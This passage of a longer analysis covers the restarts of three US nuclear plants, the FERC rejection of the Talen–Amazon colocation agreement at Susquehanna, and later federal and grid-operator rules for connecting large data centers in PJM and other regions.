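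A developer without an old plant in the right place could not have done the same. This advantage matters more to the chokepoint question than Microsoft's contract does, because Crane lacked room on the transmission lines and Constellation already held rights to some. PJM's one-year limit normally stops owners from hoarding such rights after a plant closes, but the emergency orders at Eddystone kept that year from starting.

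### Duane Arnold and Palisades

The other two restarts have different buyers and are at different stages. The loan amounts in the table come from ExchangeMonitor's *DOE issues $1.9 billion loan for NextEra’s Duane Arnold restart* (2026).

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Closed | Buyers | Federal loan | Planned restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane | 835 | 2019 | Microsoft (20 years) | $1.0 billion | Second half of 2027 |
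| Duane Arnold | 615 | 2020 | Google (25 years) and a cooperative | $1.9 billion | Early 2029 |
| Palisades | 805 | 2022 | Two cooperatives | $1.5 billion | Early 2027 |

Duane Arnold was set to close after its main customer, the utility Alliant Energy, chose not to renew its contract, and a violent storm in August 2020 brought the closure forward, according to Iowa Public Radio's *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold* (2026). Google is now taking Alliant's place. NextEra Energy (2025), the plant's owner, says Google's contract makes the investment possible and covers the cost of producing the energy Google buys. Google also provided the initial money for the license application. The Central Iowa Power Cooperative will buy about 50 MW on the same terms, which leaves Google with roughly 565 MW.

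The NRC expects to decide on Duane Arnold's licensing requests by January 2028, about a year before the planned restart, according to Iowa Public Radio's *What restarting the Duane Arnold power plant tells us about nuclear energy* (2026). The restart will probably cost much more per megawatt than Crane's, since the federal loan alone could reach $3.1 million per megawatt.

Palisades is the furthest along. Holtec acquired it in 2022 to dismantle it and removed the fuel within weeks, but then decided to restart it. It began loading new fuel at the end of August 2026 and had to stop in September, when a fuel assembly tilted out of position. Engineers built a special machine to retrieve it. By 30 November all 204 assemblies were in place and the reactor head was back on, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still has to test the safety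 systems, heat the reactor, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid.

Palisades has little time left to restart. Its contract requires it to start generating by March 2027, according to WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026). A Holtec spokesperson said the project was on track to meet that deadline, but that was before a fuel assembly tilted.

The cooperatives Wolverine Power and Hoosier Energy will take all of Palisades' output. The Tom's Hardware headline *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* is therefore misleading, because it implies that all three plants will power AI. Cooperatives have contracted for about 855 MW of the plants' combined capacity, and Microsoft and Google for the other 1,400 MW.

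### How much supply a restart adds

If a reactor restarts only because a hyperscaler signed a contract, the hyperscaler is using power that would not otherwise exist. That claim is weaker for Meta's contract at Clinton, where the reactor was still running and might have stayed open anyway.

The restarts may not have needed hyperscalers. Palisades found buyers among rural cooperatives, with the help of a federal loan. PJM's capacity prices have risen so much since 2024 that Constellation might also have found other customers for Crane. If so, the region would have gained the same supply without Microsoft's deal, but a competitor would have had a chance at the contract.

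New data centers can also use up the power a restart adds. Deputy Energy Secretary James Danly argues that more generation lowers electricity rates, "all things being equal", even when one company has a contract for the output, and that more customers can share the grid's fixed costs. His first point holds if demand stays the same. But Google is considering a data center directly south of Duane Arnold, and if it used as much power as Google's share of the plant's output, only the cooperative's 50 MW would be left to help lower local prices. The effect on other customers' share of fixed costs depends on what the data center pays toward the grid and what new equipment it requires.

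Plant closures also offset most of the gain. Crane would add 803 MW of capacity to PJM, but the two Eddystone units took 760 MW out, so the region would be only 43 MW ahead of early 2025. The restart did not cause Eddystone's closure, which Constellation had announced in 2023, before Microsoft signed.

At 90% output, the three reactors would together produce about 18 TWh a year, or 4% of the growth in data center consumption that Smith and colleagues project for 2024 to 2030.

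### How many closed reactors are left

Owners closed thirteen US reactors between 2013 and 2022 and are now restarting three of them. Some of the other ten closed because of expensive defects, such as the cracked containment building at Crystal River in Florida and the faulty steam generators at San Onofre in California. Others closed for reasons closer to Crane's, and Nuclear News' *Crane restart boosted by $1B LPO loan* (2025) places Oyster Creek in New Jersey and Pilgrim in Massachusetts in the same wave of closures as Crane.

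Most of these ten are poor candidates for restart because their owners have been dismantling them for years, and crews have already cut up the reactor vessels at several. The two Indian Point units near New York City closed most recently, in 2020 and 2021, but Holtec began dismantling them soon afterward. Probably only three closed reactors could therefore return at a cost like Crane's, and buyers have already contracted for all of their output.

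A company that wants more nuclear power now has to pay for uprates, as Amazon and Google are doing, or wait for new reactors. Microsoft's rivals can't easily copy its deal, but they don't need to, because the 1,400 MW that Microsoft and Google obtained from restarts is about 1% of the grid connections that Smith and colleagues expect US data centers to need in 2030.

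## Amazon, Talen and the colocation agreement FERC rejected in 2024

In March 2024, Amazon paid $650 million for a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It planned to connect the campus directly to the reactors instead of getting their power through the grid. Talen Energy, the plant's main owner, sold Amazon the campus and agreed to supply the power under a long-term contract. World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement* gives the planned size of the campus as 960 MW, or 38% of the plant's 2,520 MW.

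In November 2024, FERC refused to raise the limit on colocated load from 300 to 480 MW, basing its decision on a narrow rule about nonstandard contracts. The decision did not ban colocation. It also did not settle whether a colocated data center still uses the grid and should help pay for it, which the companies in the case disputed.

### How the data center connects to the plant

Each of Susquehanna's two reactors drives a generator that sends power to the transmission lines of PPL Electric Utilities, the local utility. The data center connects before the power reaches those lines, behind the meter that measures what the plant delivers to the grid. If a unit produces 1,260 MW and the data center takes 150 MW, the meter records 1,110 MW.

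The reactors also have to stay connected to the grid, because a nuclear plant needs outside electricity to operate. This makes the data center hard to isolate, since any line connecting it to the plant also connects it to the grid. If a reactor trips, or shuts down suddenly, power can flow from PPL's lines through the plant and into the data center. PPL warned that demand it had never been able to see would then appear on its network without notice.

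In November 2023, before Amazon bought the campus, one of the reactors had an unplanned outage and the data center drew power from the grid for several hours, although Talen had meant the other reactor to supply it. According to FERC, Talen paid for the service and installed more protective equipment. If a reactor trips now, duplicate signals go to an isolation breaker, a switch that cuts the data center off from the grid. The data center then has to run on its own backup generators or shut down, unless PJM allows the other reactor to take over.

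Talen also has to give up capacity interconnection rights, because it cannot promise the same power to both the grid and the data center. By 2024 Unit 1 had lost 148 MW of these rights because of the data center and another 13 MW because of its past performance, which left 1,099 MW. Unit 2 had lost only 13 MW.

The terms PJM proposed in June 2024 would have made these cuts hard to reverse. If the data center used less power than planned, Talen would have had to go through a new process to recover the unused rights. A company could therefore have taken capacity out of the region's supply before it had computers to run on it. The plant's owner would have lost the revenue from selling that capacity to PJM, but a hyperscaler could have compensated the owner.

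### Backup from the second reactor

Reactors shut down for refueling and faults, but a data center needs power all year. Talen wanted Unit 2 to supply the data center when Unit 1 was out of service, and vice versa, but the backup unit's capacity has already been sold to the grid.

If the data center takes 480 MW from Unit 1, the grid receives 780 MW from Unit 1 and 1,260 MW from Unit 2. If Unit 1 trips and the breaker opens, the grid loses 780 MW. If Unit 2 then supplies the data center, the grid loses another 480 MW, for a total of 1,260 MW. Other customers then bear the loss of the entire reactor, as they would if the data center were an ordinary grid customer. Without backup from Unit 2, the data center bears 480 MW of the loss.

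PJM's proposed terms addressed this problem by barring Talen from installing equipment that would automatically switch the data center to the other reactor. Talen would have had to ask PJM for permission to switch during both planned and unplanned outages, and PJM would first have checked whether the region needed the power. In some cases Talen would also have had to buy replacement capacity from another plant. If it failed to meet the backup unit's obligations to the grid, it could have faced penalties.

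Under these terms, Amazon would have been connected directly to the plant but would have had no guaranteed claim on Unit 2's output. PJM could have kept that output for other customers when power was scarcest.

### From 300 to 480 MW, and the limit on going further

Talen began planning for data centers at Susquehanna years before the Amazon sale. In April 2021 PJM filed an agreement to study the effects of connecting them. In February 2023 it filed the terms for the first 300 MW, and nobody objected. FERC's staff accepted them six weeks later under authority delegated by the commissioners. In May 2024 the staff accepted another uncontested amendment, which recorded the cuts in capacity rights. The commissioners had still not voted on the arrangement when PJM asked for 480 MW on 3 June 2024.

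PJM had found that sending up to 480 MW of the plant's output to the data center would have no significant effect on the transmission system. Above that level it found "generation deliverability violations", meaning the grid could no longer carry the output of its power plants to customers under the conditions PJM tests. When a reactor sends less power to the grid, plants elsewhere have to replace it, and their power travels over different lines. Some of those lines would need upgrades before the data center could take 960 MW.

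Talen had also started on these upgrades. In September 2024, PJM filed a construction agreement with another transmission company, Mid-Atlantic Interstate Transmission, for work that would eventually allow the full 960 MW, according to TipRanks' *Talen Energy Susquehanna permitted to decrease amount of power supply provided*. Building beside the plant would therefore have let Amazon avoid waiting for transmission upgrades for the first 480 MW of its campus, but not for the second.

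Amazon would have used all of the 480 MW that Susquehanna could divert without upgrades. Another company wanting to build beside the plant would have had to wait for new transmission equipment, even if Talen had been willing to sell it power.

### Whether the data center would use the grid

Two large utilities, Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), protested the agreement in June 2024. They do not own the lines at Susquehanna, but they expected the owners of other plants to copy the agreement's terms. They asked FERC to hold a hearing on the facts or reject the filing.

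Exelon and AEP objected mainly to a clause stating that the data center was "not Network Load". PJM's tariff offered network service and point-to-point service, and the data center would have taken neither, so it would have paid nothing for transmission. The two companies argued that this created a category of customer the tariff did not allow. They cited a 2020 case in which, by their account, FERC had refused to create a special service for the passenger railroad Amtrak.

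They also argued that the data center would rely on the grid even if it never drew energy from it. A data center's demand goes up and down, while a reactor normally runs at steady output. If the computers suddenly use 20 MW less, that power flows onto the grid, and other plants have to produce 20 MW less to keep supply and demand equal. Other plants also help hold the voltage steady, keep reserves ready, and provide the power to restart the system after a blackout, which Susquehanna cannot do.

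Talen replied that the data center had no right to grid power and that drawing any by accident would breach the agreement. Constellation and Vistra, which had an interest in similar deals, supported Talen. Constellation argued that a fully isolated data center does not use these balancing services. It said that if anyone uses them, the power plant does, and FERC has chosen not to charge power plants for them.

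The utilities had the stronger physical argument. An isolation breaker stops the data center from drawing grid power after the reactor trips, but it does nothing about changes in demand while the reactor is running. PJM also moved toward the utilities' position. It told FERC that the question was still open, but at a Maryland hearing in September 2024 it acknowledged that colocated load "benefits from the use of the transmission system" in any configuration. PJM's independent market monitor went further and called fully isolating a data center at a nuclear plant an "illusion".

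### The $140 million dispute

A data center that uses some grid services should not necessarily pay as much as a customer that takes all its power from the grid. Exelon and AEP estimated that the arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year in costs to other customers. Their experts based that figure on what a data center with an average demand of 98% of 480 MW would pay under PPL's rate for large customers, including transmission, distribution, surcharges and taxes. It works out to about $34 per MWh.

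Talen argued that the estimate represented income PPL would miss out on, and that no existing cost would move to anyone else. PPL had built nothing to serve the data center, so its other customers were not paying for equipment that now stood idle. PPL itself told FERC that the estimate was too high.

In a simplified example, a region's grid costs $700 million a year and its customers have a combined peak demand of 7,000 MW. A data center with a demand of 500 MW then arrives. The table shows what each side was measuring, assuming that all grid customers share the cost in proportion to their demand.

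| Where the data center connects | Total grid cost | Data center pays | Everyone else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the power plant, paying nothing for the grid | $700 million | $0 | $700 million |
| To the grid, with no new lines | $700 million | $47 million | $653 million |
| To the grid, with new lines costing $80 million a year | $780 million | $52 million | $728 million |

If the data center connects at the plant and really adds no costs, other customers pay no more than before. But they miss out on the $47 million they would have saved if it had joined a grid with room to spare. If joining the grid would require expensive new lines and everyone shared the cost, other customers would be better off with the data center at the plant. Constellation made this last argument against the utilities and accused the opponents of wanting to build more transmission, on which utilities earn a regulated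 return.

The $140 million was therefore a poor measure of harm. It included a grid customer's whole bill, with taxes, but left out the cost of connecting that customer. Zero was too low, though, because the data center would have used balancing services that others paid for. A fair charge would have depended on how much it used them, and FERC never held the hearing that could have established this.

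The parties also disagreed about how colocation affects electricity prices. Talen's experts argued, correctly, that a data center raises prices by the same amount whether it connects at a plant or to the grid. But if colocation lets the data center open several years earlier, other customers also face the higher prices that much sooner.

The market monitor was more worried about what would happen if every nuclear plant in PJM made the same kind of deal. It argued that energy and capacity prices would rise, and that power would have to flow differently across a grid that utilities had built largely around those plants. Talen's argument about prices answers part of this objection, because much of the increase would come from the new demand itself, but it doesn't address the transmission concern, which PJM's study supported for anything above 480 MW at Susquehanna.

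### Why two commissioners voted to reject

FERC decided the case on 1 November 2024 without settling any of these disputes. It applied a test that goes back to Order No. 2003, which requires transmission providers to offer a standard interconnection agreement to power plants larger than 20 MW. The order is meant partly to prevent a company that owns both power lines and plants from giving its own plants better terms than competing plants get.

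A transmission provider can ask for nonstandard terms in unusual cases, but it must show that specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues or other unique factors make each change necessary. Showing that the new terms are as good as the standard ones, or better, is not enough. In August 2024 FERC's staff asked PJM to explain how its proposed terms met this test. PJM answered that it had written the terms for this one connection, and that Susquehanna was the first existing nuclear plant to be paired with a large data center in this way.

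Commissioners Mark Christie and Lindsay See were not convinced. PJM had published general guidance on colocation in April 2024, two months before the filing, and many of the proposed terms closely followed it, including the rules for backup from the second reactor, the clause on network load and the procedure for adding more data centers. According to the record, other companies also wanted similar arrangements. The commissioners reasoned that if PJM intended to offer the same terms to everyone, nothing unique to Susquehanna made them necessary.

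PJM's explanations had weakened its case. It said one clause was necessary because some plant owners, though not Susquehanna, believed they could add data centers without telling PJM. It said another would clear up confusion among other companies, but acknowledged that Susquehanna was not confused. These are good reasons for a general rule, but they do not show why Susquehanna needed separate terms.

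Talen objected that the test exists to prevent favoritism and that nobody was being favored here. PJM does not own power plants, so it could not have been helping its own, and all three parties supported the agreement. But special terms can also give one data center owner an advantage over its rivals. FERC cited a 2006 case in which a utility, MidAmerican, had offered a wind farm special insurance terms. FERC rejected those terms because the same benefit should be available to all customers through open rules.

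The decision's weakness is that it left PJM with no general rule to follow. PJM's members had discussed colocation for almost two years without agreeing on one, and FERC rejected the terms as too general without providing general terms of its own. It acknowledged the gap more than a year later, when it found that PJM's tariff was not clear or consistent enough about plants that serve colocated load, as FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) recounts.

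The rejection also left the older agreement for 300 MW in force, without the new restrictions on backup power. The market monitor, which opposed the filing, agreed that the new terms covered reliability problems that the old ones did not address. Talen had already installed the isolation equipment, so the data center was better protected than the old agreement required. But the detailed rules on when Unit 2 could take over did not take effect.

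### Christie's concurrence and Phillips's dissent

The vote was two to one, and the other two commissioners did not take part. Christie wrote separately that he had an open mind about colocation and that the arrangement at Susquehanna might be lawful, but that PJM had not proved it. He was concerned that approval would set a precedent for similar deals, with large effects on reliability and customers' bills. FERC had held a conference on colocation that same day, and he wanted the commission to "get it right".

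Willie Phillips, then FERC's chairman, dissented. He thought the first connection of its kind was the sort of case for which FERC allows nonstandard terms, and that general guidance from PJM did not change this. He would have accepted the agreement and required PJM to report regularly on how it worked, including on the use of backup power. PJM's members could have written general rules in the meantime. The agreement allowed FERC to change its terms later, so he did not think approval would have bound FERC to them.

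Phillips also called the decision a risk to national security, arguing that the United States needs data centers to keep its lead in AI. Christie and See replied that he had given no details of how rejecting one agreement would cause this harm. They were right that the claim was vague. The case concerned an extra 180 MW at one site, and Phillips did not show that Amazon had nowhere else to put that load.

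His proposal to approve the agreement and watch the results was more persuasive. PJM had found no need for upgrades below 480 MW, and a year of operation would have produced better evidence on backup power than the companies' competing predictions. But other plants might have asked for the same terms before that evidence came in, and once companies had built data centers on those terms, changing them would have been harder politically and commercially.

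Phillips also disagreed with the utilities' wider argument. In February 2025 he voted to reject an Exelon proposal that would have required every load synchronized with the grid to take network or point-to-point service. In a FERC statement explaining his vote, he said he thought data centers should pay a fair share of grid costs, but that being connected to the grid did not determine that share.

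### Rehearing and appeal

Talen said FERC had made a mistake and that the decision would have a "chilling effect" on economic development, according to TipRanks' *Talen Energy believes FERC erred, says evaluating options*. Its subsidiary, Susquehanna Nuclear, asked FERC to reconsider. PJM, which had filed the agreement, did not pursue it further.

Susquehanna argued that FERC had changed its test by requiring nonstandard terms to serve a "unique interest", when previously a company had only to show that the terms were necessary. On 10 April 2025 FERC again ruled against Susquehanna by two votes to one, with Phillips dissenting. FERC said it had consistently treated uniqueness as an essential part of deciding whether terms were necessary.

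At Vistra's request, FERC confirmed that it was not restricting colocation in general, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Again Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2025). Other companies could still file nonstandard agreements for plants that serve colocated data centers, and the Susquehanna decision would not count against them. In practice, though, the owner of a second or third plant would find it harder to show that its situation was unique, so this option was available mainly to projects with some unusual feature.

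Susquehanna also took the case to the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, where part of the dispute was over the word "other" in FERC's test for nonstandard terms. FERC accepts such terms for "specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues, or other unique factors". The *Brief of Respondent Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025) argues that "other" shows that the reliability concerns and legal issues must be unique too. Susquehanna argued that only the last item must be unique, so a serious reliability problem could justify special terms even if other plants had the same problem.

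Susquehanna also argued on appeal that FERC should have taken into account that PJM had apparently withdrawn its guidance in March 2025, a month before FERC's second decision. FERC answered that it had to judge the agreement on the evidence available in November 2024, and that Susquehanna had never asked it to reopen the record. This may be sound procedure, but as a result FERC upheld a rejection based largely on guidance that no longer applied.

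By October 2025, FERC had asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that a victory would no longer help Susquehanna because Talen and Amazon had agreed to give up the colocation arrangement. The court had not yet scheduled oral argument.

### The 2025 contract for 1,920 MW

On 11 June 2025 Talen and Amazon announced a new contract for up to 1,920 MW through 2042. The power would go to the campus beside the Susquehanna plant and could also go to other Amazon sites in Pennsylvania. Deliveries would rise to the full amount by 2032 at the latest, according to Talen Energy (2025). The companies also agreed to look into raising the plant's output and building small reactors elsewhere in the state, but did not commit to either.

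The new arrangement is in front of the meter, with PPL carrying the power to Amazon and Talen acting as Amazon's retail supplier. The existing 300 MW connection was to switch over too, after PPL reconfigured its transmission equipment. Talen expected this in the spring of 2026, while one of the reactors was down for refueling. According to Energy Central's *Talen to sell Amazon 1.9 GW from Susquehanna nuclear plant*, the deal did not require FERC's approval because a plant that delivers all its power to the grid needs no special terms for a data center.

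Talen expects $18 billion in revenue from the contract. If it delivered the full amount from the start, at 90% of maximum output, the price would average about $68 per MWh. Since deliveries will build up over several years, the actual average is probably higher.

Amazon now has to pay for transmission, which was the main thing Exelon and AEP had wanted. PPL's president, Christine Martin, said large customers like data centers lower the transmission part of everyone's bills because they pay such high charges. This is the saving in the second row of the table above, and it depends on how much PPL has to spend on new equipment. PPL has a reason to emphasize the saving, because the company now earns money from delivering Amazon's power.

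### What the rejection cost Amazon

The immediate loss was the extra 180 MW, which Amazon probably could not have used straight away. By 2024 Talen had given up capacity rights for the data center at only one reactor, which suggests that the data center was using no more than about half of the 300 MW. Builders were still working on the campus in June 2025, according to *Amazon and Talen Energy expand nuclear power supply deal* (Tomich, 2025).

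The rejection also put the plan for 960 MW in doubt. Amazon had bought the campus expecting to connect all of it to the plant, and it now had permission for less than a third. But the last 480 MW would have depended on transmission upgrades even if FERC had approved the agreement.

FERC's rejection delayed the deal by between ten months and about two years. PJM had asked for the 480 MW limit to take effect on 3 August 2024. Talen and Amazon announced their new contract ten months later, and the change to grid supply was due about ten months after that. The delay for additional computers could be longer, because these dates do not show when PPL could deliver more than 300 MW to the campus, which matters more to Amazon than the date of the contract.

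If Exelon and AEP's estimate were correct, Amazon would pay $140 million a year in grid charges for 480 MW. At the earlier assumptions of 1.5 kW and $30,000 per accelerator, this would add about 7% to the annual cost of the accelerators that 480 MW supports. Amazon could afford these charges much more easily than it could afford to leave the accelerators idle while it waits for power.

In return, Amazon got a contract for twice the power it had planned to use at the campus, and can spread it across several sites. Its data centers also no longer depend on one reactor, with PJM's permission needed to use the other. If Susquehanna stops generating, the grid can supply them from other plants, although Amazon may have to pay the market price.

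Amazon gave up the chance to add large amounts of computing at the plant without ordinary grid service. It now depends on PPL to build connections, as its competitors do. Its claim on the plant's output is stronger than before, because 1,920 MW is about 87% of Talen's 2,200 MW share. Talen will have little left to sell to another hyperscaler before 2042. But that output now goes to the grid, where Amazon's rivals can still buy energy, and Talen no longer has to give up capacity rights to supply Amazon.

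## Federal and state rules for data center connections since 2025

When FERC rejected the larger Susquehanna agreement in 2024, PJM had no general rules for colocation. FERC has since ordered PJM to write them, and in June 2026 it ordered six grid operators, including PJM, to justify or change their rules for large loads. PJM's new rules make colocation at an existing plant more expensive and give new plants faster ways to connect. FERC also blocked a PJM plan under which new data centers that did not bring new supply would lose power first. A contract with a plant that supplies the grid therefore still gives a data center in PJM no priority over its rivals in a shortage.

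### The inquiry into PJM's colocation rules

FERC (2025) opened its inquiry that February, writing that colocation was becoming "increasingly common" in PJM. PJM's tariff did not specify which transmission service a colocated data center had to take, how PJM would study its effects, or what the data center would pay for the services that keep the grid stable. FERC also worried that colocated data centers can open sooner than others, which leaves PJM less time to find new supply.

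PJM replied in March that its tariff was adequate but could be improved. It described eight ways to serve a colocated data center, five of them new, and found problems with three of the eight. On 18 December, FERC rejected PJM's defense of the tariff in its *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), mainly because PJM offered no service designed for data centers that can limit how much power they draw from the grid.

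Anyone who uses a plant on PJM's grid to serve a colocated data center must now name a customer to take transmission service for the data center and pay the charges. That customer can be the data center or, where state law allows, an intermediary company. The only alternative is to disconnect the plant from PJM's grid altogether. A gas plant could do this, but a nuclear plant has to stay connected.

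### The new transmission services

A colocated data center can still take ordinary network service. PJM then plans its grid and buys capacity for the data center's entire demand, including the part the neighboring plant normally supplies. FERC also ordered PJM to offer three other services.

| Service | Power available from the grid | Capacity charge | Priority in a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Entire demand at any time | On entire demand | Firm |
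| Interim network (new) | What PJM can reliably spare until it completes upgrades | None | Cut before firm customers |
| Firm contract demand (new) | A fixed number of megawatts | On that number | Firm |
| Non-firm contract demand (new) | A chosen amount, when the lines have room | None | Cut before firm customers |

A customer with interim service moves to network service once the upgrades are complete. The two contract demand services are permanent, and a customer can combine them, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025).

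Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000 MW data center beside a 900 MW plant. If transmission costs $100,000 per MW a year, as in the earlier grid example, network service would cost the data center $100 million a year, while 100 MW of firm contract demand would cost $10 million.

But if the plant stops, a data center with only the cheaper service has to cut its draw to 100 MW. On the earlier assumptions, the other 900 MW supports 600,000 accelerators, and leaving them idle wastes nearly $10 million a day. Nine days would use up the year's $90 million saving, and refueling a reactor usually takes longer. A data center beside a single reactor would therefore need backup generators, or non-firm service to cover planned outages.

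PJM had proposed to sell non-firm service only while the plant was out of operation. It also wanted to require each data center to reserve enough service to cover its entire demand. FERC rejected both limits in June 2026 and let customers reserve any amount of non-firm service, including 0 MW, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

Even a data center that reserves 0 MW must pay for regulation (the constant balancing of supply and demand) and black start (the ability to restart the grid after a blackout), based on its entire demand. FERC thus accepted part of what Exelon and AEP had argued about Susquehanna. But such a data center pays nothing toward the power lines, which is close to what Talen wanted.

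Commissioner Judy Chang argued for a minimum charge, according to Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026). In June, FERC found too little evidence to justify an extra charge on customers that reserve little or no service but still rely on the grid to stay synchronized. It left utilities and others free to raise the question again.

FERC was stricter with customers that draw more than they have reserved. They must install equipment that limits their draw, and they will pay penalties based on twice the rate for firm contract demand. After a second failure to follow a curtailment order, they lose the service. FERC also barred customers from switching from firm to non-firm service for five years, to stop them from doing so whenever going without capacity looks inexpensive.

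The new services make it somewhat easier for one buyer to reserve a plant's output, because they lower the cost of colocation and let a data center open before grid upgrades are complete. They also gave colocated data centers an option that most others lacked. FERC began to address this imbalance in June 2026, when it asked grid operators to consider flexible service for other large loads.

PJM first proposed to start the services in June 2029, and FERC urged it to move faster. In November 2026 PJM asked for a start date of 16 March 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

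### Existing plants that switch to a colocated customer

Supplying a data center directly from an existing plant can require grid upgrades, as it would have at Susquehanna above 480 MW. Under the December order, the plant's owner pays for these upgrades, including any needed because its capacity interconnection rights are reduced. The owner cannot supply the data center until the upgrades, protective equipment and meters are in service.

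Exelon and another large utility, FirstEnergy, asked FERC to reconsider. They argued that all customers normally share the cost of transmission because all benefit from it. The utilities said other customers would subsidize colocated data centers' use of the wider grid if those data centers paid only for the upgrades they caused. They also predicted that developers would make speculative requests and shop around for the cheapest places to connect.

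FERC upheld the rule in June 2026. It answered that the plant's owner bears the cost of the upgrades because the owner's decision to change the plant's use makes them necessary, and that the data center's customer pays separately for transmission service. PJM's tariff already made owners pay when they reduced a plant's capacity for other reasons. FERC dismissed the predicted side effects as speculative.

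The prediction about shopping around is still plausible, because the first buyer at a plant can use up all the output the plant can divert without upgrades. FERC's rule protects other customers from the cost of later upgrades, but it doesn't divide the output available without upgrades among competing data centers.

Constellation asked FERC to let a plant keep all its capacity rights while serving a colocated data center, even though the plant could not then have met its full obligation to offer power to PJM's day-ahead market. FERC refused, reasoning that PJM would be paying the full price for an inferior product.

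Owners therefore have to give up capacity revenue. PJM's July 2026 auction reached its price cap of $325 per MW per day, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. At that price, giving up 480 MW of capacity would cost an owner about $57 million a year. A hyperscaler could afford to cover that loss, which is about 3% of the annual cost of the accelerators that 480 MW supports.

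These rules make it harder to reserve an existing plant's power through colocation, mainly because of the wait for upgrades. They have little effect on a contract like Amazon's current one at Susquehanna, under which the plant delivers its power to the grid and keeps its capacity rights.

### Faster routes for new plants

FERC wanted colocation to encourage new supply. According to Jones Day, Commissioner David Rosner said the policy's "major emphasis" was on large customers building and paying for new generation. In April 2026, FERC accepted PJM rules that give developers of new plants several ways to save time.

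A developer can ask to send only part of a plant's output to the grid, and PJM then studies only the upgrades needed for that amount. For example, the developer of a new 1,000 MW gas plant beside a 900 MW data center could request a 100 MW connection. A project that needs no upgrades or further studies can skip later stages of the process. A plant can also start running before its permanent connection is complete if PJM finds that the grid can handle it, according to National Law Review's *FERC Provides Further Guidance on Co-Located Load Interconnection*.

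These options weaken the position of a company that has bought up existing plants, because its rivals can build their own supply sooner, though those rivals still need turbines, fuel and a site.

A new plant can also use spare capacity on an existing plant's grid connection, but only if the connection's holder agrees. This gives owners of existing plants some control over where newcomers can build. Constellation had a similar advantage when it moved unused connection rights from Eddystone to Crane.

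### The limit on behind-the-meter supply

An older PJM rule also let customers subtract power generated on site from the demand used to calculate their network service charges. PJM had designed the rule for much smaller customers, such as a warehouse with solar panels, and set no limit on how much demand they could subtract. A 1,000 MW data center with 900 MW of its own generation could in principle have paid for 100 MW of transmission and still relied on the grid for the full 1,000 MW if its plant failed. PJM would not have planned for the extra demand, and other customers would have paid for the reserves.

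FERC found the rule unreasonable in December 2025. In June 2026 it accepted a 50 MW limit on the demand a customer can subtract at one location. It exempted certain industrial plants that produce both electricity and heat, if the factory they serve stops drawing power whenever the plant stops.

The limit makes it more expensive to reserve a large plant for one site. However, customers with contracts in place on 18 December 2025 can keep using the old rule for the rest of their contracts, including any renewals the contracts already entitle them to. New competitors cannot get the same terms, so FERC has preserved an advantage for those customers that it considers unreasonable for everyone else.

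### Six orders instead of a national rule

In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to begin writing national rules for large loads. On 18 June 2026 FERC instead issued separate orders to PJM and the grid operators in the Midwest, the central states, California, New York and New England. Each operator had to show that its existing rules were adequate or propose new ones. Chairman Laura Swett said the orders would bring results faster than a national rule, but she did not exclude issuing one.

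FERC took no action in areas without one of these operators, according to Bracewell (2026). The orders therefore leave out most of the Southeast. They also leave out Texas's main grid, where a 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, sets rules for large loads.

FERC wanted clearer procedures for studying large loads, protection for other customers from upgrade costs, and flexible services for data centers that can reduce their demand. It also asked for rules on colocation and for joint studies of new plants and the large loads they will serve. The PJM order left out colocation because FERC was already handling it in the earlier case. FERC suggested applying the rules to new sites that connect to high-voltage lines and have a peak demand of at least 50 MW.

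FERC asserted exclusive authority over how grid operators study transmission service for large loads, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). FERC left retail service, retail rates and the location of data centers to the states. It could therefore make it easier for competitors to get a grid connection, but it did not regulate who could contract for an existing plant's output.

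### What the grid operators proposed

The operators filed their proposals in November 2026. PJM wants to study power plants and large loads together in a single 12-month process, instead of in separate ones that take two years. It would identify which upgrades data centers make necessary, so that states and utilities could bill the data centers directly, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, had warned PJM's board that combining the studies could cause longer delays.

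PJM expects to take the first applications for the combined process in late November 2027. Even if it meets the 12-month target, the first studies will finish near the end of 2028, and construction of any upgrades will follow. The change should reduce the advantage of companies that already have connections, but not for several years.

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, proposed limiting what other customers pay for a data center's upgrades to $500,000 per MW of new demand or $25 million, whichever is less. A 50 MW site would reach the $25 million limit, so other customers would pay at most $50,000 per MW for a 500 MW site. The data center would pay the rest over up to 40 years and provide financial security.

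SPP also proposed a service for data centers that can shut down whenever the local electricity price exceeds $25 per MWh. This could help a company connect where the grid has no room for firm service. But a company with thousands of expensive accelerators is unlikely to want to stop them at that price, which is below the $30 at which the efficient gas plant ran in the earlier market example.

New England's proposal would affect the value of existing plants most directly. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that large loads there would have to bring new supply to get firm service. A contract with an existing reactor would not meet that requirement, so a company would have less reason to reserve the reactor's output. Rivals also could not get firm service until they found new supply, even if the existing grid had room for them.

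The other three proposals deal more with the cost and terms of a connection. The Midwest's operator proposes standard contracts that require large loads to pay for their upgrades and provide financial security for them. New York's would offer firm service, non-firm service and a service for sites that draw nothing from the grid. California's would leave local utilities in charge of connections but add a temporary, flexible option. Security requirements should reduce the number of speculative requests but, like collateral in power contracts, they favor hyperscalers over smaller companies.

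### PJM's auction for new supply

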